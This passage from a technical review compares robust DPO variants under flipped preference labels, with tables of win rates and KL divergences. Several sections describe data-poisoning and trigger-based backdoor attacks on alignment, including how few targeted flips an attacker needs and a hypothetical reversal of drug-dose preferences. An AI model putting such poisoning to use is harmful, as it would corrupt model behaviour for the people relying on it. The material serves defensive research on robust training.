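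RW-DPO flagged only 30 to 31% of the flips, along with 11 to 13% of the correct labels, and at most half of its flags were right, so it did not achieve this by finding most of the flips. PLC-DPO was even less selective. It put 10 to 12% of its weight on reversed labels, and flipped comparisons received no more than their proportional share of that weight. Luo and colleagues measured this on the final model, which may have fitted many of the wrong labels, so the method could have been more selective earlier in training.

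Putting some weight on the reversed labels can't fully explain the high win rates, because cDPO also does this and did worst. Unlike cDPO, both successful methods reduce the influence of comparisons that the model fits poorly, whether or not their labels were flipped. This may improve the answers in ways unrelated to label noise, which would be consistent with the gains of three to four points when no flips were added. Both methods also became slightly less accurate at predicting clean preferences, so their higher win rates do not come from ranking the dataset's responses better.

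### The mixed record of rDPO

In this experiment, rDPO was given the true flip rate and beat DPO by 3.5 to 5.5 points. Nishimori and colleagues also gave rDPO the true rate when they tested SymPO, but it did no better than DPO on UltraFeedback with flipped labels. When Fujisawa and colleagues tested rDPO on multilingual conversations, it did slightly worse than DPO with both models.

The formulas suggest that any benefit from rDPO should depend on β, the learning rate and the length of training, which might be one reason results differ. At a margin of zero, rDPO's gradient is DPO's gradient divided by 1 − 2ε for every comparison. Early in training, rDPO is therefore equivalent to DPO with a higher learning rate, and the Adam optimiser largely cancels that difference. The two methods differ only as margins grow, when DPO's gradient fades on comparisons it already fits and rDPO's does not.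 Luo and colleagues used β = 0.01 and Nishimori and colleagues β = 0.1, but their tests also used different models, judges and flip rates, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

### PLC-DPO

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, allow for ties as well as flips. PLC stands for posterior label correction. For each comparison, the method divides its weight among three losses:

- D(z), which reinforces the label,
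- D(−z), which reverses it,
- log(1 + e^|z|), which pushes the margin towards zero.

The weights depend on how far a comparison's margin lies from a running average, measured in standard deviations. Reinforcement gets more weight when the margin is well above average and reversal when it is well below, while ties get the most weight near the average. Training uses ordinary DPO for the first 7% of steps, then gradually mixes in the new loss, mainly for comparisons where one option clearly dominates.

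Measuring from the average can favour reversing a label that the model agrees with. Suppose the average margin is 1 with a standard deviation of 1. A comparison with a margin of 0.5 agrees with the label but is below average, so at the default settings the evidence favours reversal by about six to one. RW-DPO measures from zero to avoid this. The difference may explain why PLC-DPO's corrections were so evenly spread in Luo and colleagues' test.

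On UltraFeedback without added flips, removing the reversal option lowered PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tie option lowered it only to 57.6%. These results come from single runs with a small model. The tie option mattered more when the data contained ties. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% to 68.5% as Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the comparisons with pairs of equal quality.

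They also compared PLC-DPO with ROPO, the method that mixes a sigmoid loss with filtering. These are average win rates, in per cent, against DPO trained on the same data. The rows with flips use one model and three benchmarks:

| Training data | PLC-DPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 60.7 | 59.6 |
| HH-Golden | 74.3 | 39.0 |
| Nectar | 50.6 | 34.6 |
| ORPO-mix | 50.2 | 48.9 |
| Nectar, 20% flips | 56.5 | 56.5 |
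| Nectar, 30% flips | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| ORPO-mix, 20% flips | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| ORPO-mix, 30% flips | 69.5 | 68.7 |

PLC-DPO and ROPO performed about equally with flipped labels. PLC-DPO's large overall lead comes from HH-Golden and unaltered Nectar, two datasets with fairly clean labels, where ROPO did much worse than DPO. This may be partly because ROPO's default filter removes a fifth of the comparisons, however clean they are. Using the same β and learning rate for every method may also have put ROPO at a disadvantage, since ROPO's designers had tuned both for each method.

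In another test, with 5 to 30% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, PLC-DPO led ROPO by 5 to 11 points on the Vicuna benchmark. This apparently clearer advantage is uncertain because Vicuna has only 80 prompts, which gives each win rate a sampling error of more than five points, and because both methods scored higher at 20% flips than at 5%.

PLC-DPO's estimates come from the policy it is training, so an early mistake could reinforce itself. Cho and colleagues found some evidence against this when they flipped 20% of the labels at random. The average weight on reversal was 0.47 for flipped labels and 0.20 for the rest. But when they instead flipped what they call hard pairs, at rates up to 20%, a flipped label was no more likely than an unflipped one to receive the higher reversal weight, and at 5% it was much less likely.

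## Adversarial and difficulty-dependent mislabelling

The symmetry proof fails when the probability of a flip depends on the comparison, because it requires the factor 1 − 2ε to be the same for every label. Suppose model A ranks 100 comparisons correctly and model B ranks 20 of them wrongly. If 10% of the labels flip at random, B still contradicts 16 more labels than A on average. If an attacker instead reverses the labels on ten of the 20 comparisons where the models disagree, each model contradicts ten labels, and reversing an eleventh makes B contradict fewer labels than A.

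### What a ceiling guarantees

A bounded loss still gives a weaker guarantee, which holds for any pattern of wrong labels. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, as the sigmoid, ramp and Savage losses do, reversing one label changes the loss on that comparison by at most 1. Reversing a share e of the labels therefore changes any model's average loss by at most e.

Let R be the average loss on the correct labels and R′ the average loss on the observed ones. If "chosen" is the model that minimises R′ and "best" is the one that minimises R, then

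R(chosen) ≤ R′(chosen) + e ≤ R′(best) + e ≤ R(best) + 2e.

The first and last steps use the limit on the change, and the middle step holds because the chosen model has the lowest R′. The argument applies to a finite training set and doesn't require knowing which labels are wrong or why. The factor of 2 can't be improved for the plain count of errors, since model B above has 20% errors and ties with a perfect model after 10% of the labels change.

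The guarantee is useful only when few labels are wrong. A misranked comparison has a sigmoid or ramp loss of at least 1/2 and a Savage loss of at least 1/4. If some model has almost no loss on the correct labels, the chosen model misranks at most 4e of the training comparisons under the sigmoid and ramp losses and 8e under the Savage loss. With 1% wrong labels, these limits are 4% and 8%. With 10%, they are 40% and 80%, and the 80% limit is above the 50% error rate expected from random guessing.

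Convex losses have no such guarantee. Suppose the better response in each of 100 comparisons has more of a single feature, by 1 unit in 99 comparisons and by 100 units in the last, and an attacker reverses only the last label. When the weight on that feature is zero, the 99 correct labels push it up with 99 times the slope of the loss, while the reversed label pushes it down with 100 times the slope. For any convex loss that slopes downwards at zero, the total loss is therefore minimised at a negative weight, which ranks all 100 comparisons wrongly. A single wrong label can do this in a dataset of any size if its feature difference is large enough.

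As with the five extreme comparisons earlier, the correct ranking has the lowest sigmoid loss, but gradient descent starting from zero doesn't reach it. With small steps, it stops at a weight of about −0.002, where every comparison is still misranked. The guarantee doesn't apply at that point because it covers only the global minimiser.

### Small losses and large changes in the policy

Two models with nearly the same average loss can behave very differently. Raising a margin from 5 to 10 lowers the sigmoid loss by only 0.0066, but at β = 0.1 it moves the difference in log-ratios from 50 to 100.

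An average can also hide a complete reversal on a rare topic. If 0.5% of the comparisons concern drug doses, an attacker needs to reverse just over half of their labels, or about 0.25% of all labels, to make the worse answer the majority choice. Learning the reversed preference raises a model's average loss on the correct labels by at most 0.005, which the guarantee allows.

Backdoor attacks tie harmful behaviour to a trigger, a fixed piece of text in the prompt, so the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. The clean data contain no prompts with the trigger, so a low loss on clean comparisons gives no evidence of how the model behaves when the trigger appears.

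### How many labels an attacker needs

The share of comparisons an attacker must poison depends mostly on whether the attack uses a trigger and how the attacker chooses the comparisons. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) attacked DPO on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data, which has 42,537 comparisons. With a trigger, poisoning a selected 0.5% or so of the data (roughly 212 comparisons) had an effect similar to poisoning 4 to 5% at random. Without a trigger, they had to poison a selected 25% to match the effect of poisoning 50% at random.

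The smaller figures assume a well-informed attacker. Pathmanathan and colleagues used a model trained on the clean data to help choose the comparisons, and the most effective choices varied by model. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their top choices, while Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. They also found that a lower β made the model easier to poison, presumably because the policy can then move further from the reference.

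Other studies let the attacker add comparisons. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added 2,000 comparisons to Anthropic's HH data, and these made up 4.6% of the preference pairs. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika and colleagues (2025) analysed how many comparisons an attacker must add to enforce a chosen policy, which can be a large number. According to *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), existing defences gave limited protection in earlier experiments.

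### Flips on close comparisons

Ordinary annotators make most of their mistakes where an attacker has least to gain, on responses of similar quality. A bounded loss hardly reduces the influence of these mistakes. The table uses the difficulty-dependent model of Im and Li, in which ω sets the level of uncertainty, and assumes that the trained model's margins equal the true differences in reward. The last three columns give the pull of a wrong label as a share of the strongest pull each loss can exert:

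| True difference | Wrong labels, ω = 1 | Wrong labels, ω = 2 | Sigmoid | Savage | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 44% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | 5% | 18% | 18% | 29% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 8% | 3% | 4% | 0% |

The logistic loss handles this kind of noise well at any ω. With enough data, it recovers every reward divided by ω, so the ranking stays correct. A developer who knew ω could restore the size of the policy change by dividing β by ω.

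Close comparisons remain difficult when data are limited. Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses on two behaviours from Anthropic's evaluation datasets. The distance between the average embeddings of the two classes was 18.3 for one behaviour and 5.1 for the other. Test accuracy was maintained at higher flip rates on the well-separated behaviour, but fell almost linearly on the other. This pattern appeared under all three losses, with both random and difficulty-dependent flips.

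Im and Li also expect their guarantee to hold when each comparison has its own flip rate, with the average rate in place of ε. That is plausible if the rates are unrelated to the features. But an average of 10% could also mean that annotators get every comparison of one kind wrong, and then training with any calibrated loss teaches the model the wrong ranking for that kind.

### FA-DPO: predicting flips from features

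FA-DPO, or Flipping-Aware DPO, tries to learn which kinds of comparison have wrong labels. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assume that an annotator first forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry model and that outside factors, such as distraction or tampering, then flip the label with a probability that depends on the comparison. They predict this probability with a logistic regression on six features, which are the average and the absolute difference of the two responses'

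- lengths,
- log-probabilities under the policy,
- implicit rewards.

These features all stay the same when the two responses are swapped, so the predicted flip rate depends on the pair being compared and not on which response the annotator marked as better.

The loss is the exact likelihood from the previous section with a separate flip rate ε for each comparison, so for ε between 0 and 1/2 it has a ceiling of −log ε. A comparison's pull is

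(1 − 2ε)p(1 − p) / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε), where p = σ(z).

At a margin of zero, the pull is 0.4 when ε = 10%, zero when ε = 50% and −0.4 when ε = 90%. The negative pull reverses the label. RW-DPO differs because it infers each flip rate from the margin.

Training starts with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the flip model and updating the policy. The theory covers each update separately. If the flip rates are correct, the policy converges to the one that clean labels would produce. The flip model converges to the correct rates if the policy already gives the true preference probabilities. Neither result shows that alternating the two updates converges from a poor starting point.

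A bad start is a risk because replacing every p with 1 − p and every ε with 1 − ε leaves the likelihood unchanged. The assumption that the labels are mostly right can therefore fit the data as well as the assumption that they are mostly wrong. The initial DPO phase favours the first, which may partly explain why accuracy on HH Golden with 20% of labels flipped was 97 to 99% with this phase and 77 to 85% without it.

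### FA-DPO's results

Xu and colleagues simulated flips with a randomly initialised logistic model of the same kind of features, reversing every label whose flip probability exceeded 0.8. These are the results for Pythia-1B with 40% of labels flipped, in per cent. Accuracy is on clean test comparisons, and wins are against the model before preference tuning, as judged by DeepSeek-V3:

| Method | UltraFeedback, accuracy | UltraFeedback, wins | HH Golden, accuracy | HH Golden, wins |
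|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.9 | 64.4 | 58.6 | 26.9 |
| cDPO | 53.9 | 67.1 | 60.9 | 49.1 |
| rDPO | 47.7 | 57.8 | 56.8 | 54.1 |
| ROPO | 54.1 | 67.3 | 62.0 | 49.2 |
| FA-DPO | 70.8 | 69.8 | 98.8 | 78.6 |

FA-DPO's very large lead in accuracy carried over only weakly to answer quality on UltraFeedback, where its win rate was 2.6 points higher than ROPO's. The lead carried over better with larger models. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, FA-DPO's win rate was 68.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 56.1% for DPO, and 59.0% on Mistral-7B, compared with 35.4% for DPO.

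ROPO's mostly bounded loss gained only two to three points of accuracy over DPO in the table. Labels were flipped according to a threshold, so some kinds of comparison had only wrong labels. With no correct labels of the same kind to counter them, a model trained on these comparisons learns the reversed preference and gives the wrong labels positive margins. A loss that ignores examples with negative margins therefore doesn't exclude them.

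The test also suits FA-DPO unusually well, because the flips closely followed response length and its flip model used length features in these runs. The model's predicted flip probabilities correlated at 0.94 with the true ones. If annotators' mistakes depended on something the features miss, such as whether a factual claim is true, the flip model would have much less information for predicting them. We can also learn little from the experiment about mistakes on close comparisons, because Xu and colleagues removed UltraFeedback pairs with a score difference of 0.5 or less before adding flips.

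### Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K

Yang and colleagues defend against label flips chosen by an attacker without trying to identify the flipped labels. In a log-linear policy, reversing the label of a comparison with feature difference v shifts the gradient by a constant amount, β‖v‖ in size, and they use this size as the comparison's impact score. The score doesn't depend on which response the label favours, so an attacker can't change it by flipping labels.

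Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the highest scores before training, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. In the earlier example, where one comparison has a feature difference of 100, Trim-1 removes that comparison whether or not the attacker flipped its label, and learns the correct ranking from the other 99.

Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but down-weights the K with the highest scores, giving the r-th highest a weight of e^(−(K + 1 − r)/τ). In the main experiment, K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, so the weight rises from 0.09 for the highest score to almost 1 for the K-th highest. The method approaches Trim-K as τ shrinks and ordinary DPO as τ grows.

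Removing comparisons also removes correct labels, so the guarantee has two bounds. If trimming removes K of N comparisons and the highest remaining score is δ, the surviving flips shift the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K). The bias from the missing data is at most (Kδ + S)/N, where S is the sum of the removed scores. In the example, with β = 1, these bounds are 0.01 and 1.01.

Without any defence, K flips can shift the gradient by at most S/N, which is 1 in the example. The limit on the bias from trimming already includes S/N, so this guarantee is never better than the one for undefended DPO. The actual bias can be much smaller if the removed comparisons resemble the rest, and any advantage of trimming must come from this smaller bias.

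### Results on three datasets

The main test used 160,000 comparisons from SHP and reversed 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the comparisons with the highest impact scores, or with a targeted attack that Yang and colleagues had developed in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) to steer training towards a chosen policy. The figures are average KL divergences from the policy that DPO learns on clean labels, over 100 candidate responses per prompt. Lower is better:

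| Method | Random | Highest impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with quadratic penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

Trim-K removed every flip in the highest-impact attack. Its remaining divergence of 0.018 came from discarding 30% of the data, since it had the same divergence on clean data with the same K. Soft-Trim-K's divergence in that clean setting was 0.007. In the targeted attack, only 42% of the flips were among the comparisons that Trim-K removes, and trimming alone did worse than no defence.

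rDPO was the best method under random flips and the worst under the targeted attack, even though it had the true flip rate in both cases. Its correction assumes that the flips are random. Dr. DPO's result matters more for bounded losses, because at the setting used here it has the same minimisers as the sigmoid loss. Under the targeted attack, its policy ended up almost four times as far from the clean policy as DPO's. Yang and colleagues suggest that when a model fits the attacked labels, the correct labels that oppose them become the ones it contradicts, and Dr. DPO then gives those correct labels less weight.

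KLDPO, which gives more weight to comparisons with a high loss, had a divergence of only 0.107 under the same attack. Its divergence from the clean policy was also 0.089 when no labels were wrong, so part of its stability comes from a training rule that produces a different policy with or without the attack.

Smaller tests repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. These divergences cover only two responses per prompt, so they are not comparable with those above:

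| Dataset | Flips | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

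The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement at 30%. Adding trimming lowers the divergence by a further 0.001 to 0.004, and trimming alone is worse than plain DPO on all three datasets. At 5%, plain DPO matches or beats every defence in the table.

Choosing K is also difficult. With 20% of labels reversed, Yang and colleagues tried assumed shares of reversed labels from 0 to 32% and picked the best by comparing the results with the clean policy, which a real developer would not have. For trimming without a penalty, the best choice was usually not to trim.

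All these policies are linear in features from a small frozen embedding model, and the divergence measures closeness to the clean policy, not the quality of the answers. In a preliminary test with a small neural network on top of such features, trimming with a penalty again did best when 30% of labels were flipped, with a divergence of 0.115, against 0.141 for the penalty alone and 0.213 for DPO. In a non-linear policy, impact scores change during training, and recomputing them every 500 steps lowered the divergence to 0.106.

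### Removing by geometry or ignoring by margin

Trimming and bounded losses fail in different situations. Trimming relies on impact scores, which wrong labels can't corrupt in a log-linear policy because the scores are fixed before training. Bounded losses rely on margins computed by the model during training, when wrong labels have already influenced it. In the example with one reversed label out of 100, trimming finds the right ranking from any starting point, while the sigmoid loss can get stuck with every comparison misranked.

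However, the scores do not indicate which labels are wrong. If all feature differences have the same length, Trim-K removes an arbitrary set of comparisons, while a bounded loss can still ignore labels that conflict with most labels on similar comparisons. Trimming also discards high-impact comparisons that there is good reason to trust.

Trimming could remove the few comparisons that dominate the first steps, and a bounded loss could then handle the rest. In the example, gradient descent on the sigmoid loss ranks everything correctly once the extreme comparison is removed. Yang and colleagues combine trimming only with DPO's logistic loss.

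### When the minority is not mistaken

Disagreement between groups of annotators can produce exactly the same labels as random flips. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer concise answers and 20% prefer detailed ones, and nobody makes a mistake. If the majority favours a response with probability p and the minority's preferences are the reverse, a label favours that response with probability

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p).

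This is the formula for a flip rate of 20%, so no loss that depends only on the margin can distinguish the two cases. The developer wants the model to disregard mistaken labels, but if the labels reflect annotators' real preferences, the developer may want it to offer both kinds of answer or to ask the user.

The sigmoid loss already pushes any majority preference towards 100%, which removes the minority's view from the modelled preference. FA-DPO can go further, because a group's views often concern particular kinds of prompt or response. If FA-DPO's features identify a kind of comparison for which the minority happened to supply most of the labels, the estimated flip rate there can exceed one half, and training then reverses those labels.

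Knowing who gave each label helps to separate random errors from real differences in preference. An annotator who errs at random 20% of the time has about a one in ten million chance of contradicting the majority on ten similar comparisons in a row, while someone who prefers more detailed answers than the majority does would do so routinely. But the same information can also make things worse, because a method such as *RE-PO*, which estimates each annotator's reliability, could give that person a reliability near zero and count each of their labels as evidence for the majority's view.

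In the extended version of the FA-DPO paper, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) place disagreement between groups in a separate line of research on group robustness, which aims to reduce differences in how well a model serves each group. That usually means giving more weight to labels the model fits poorly, whereas a redescending loss gives them less. A developer therefore has to decide which disagreements count as errors before choosing the loss.
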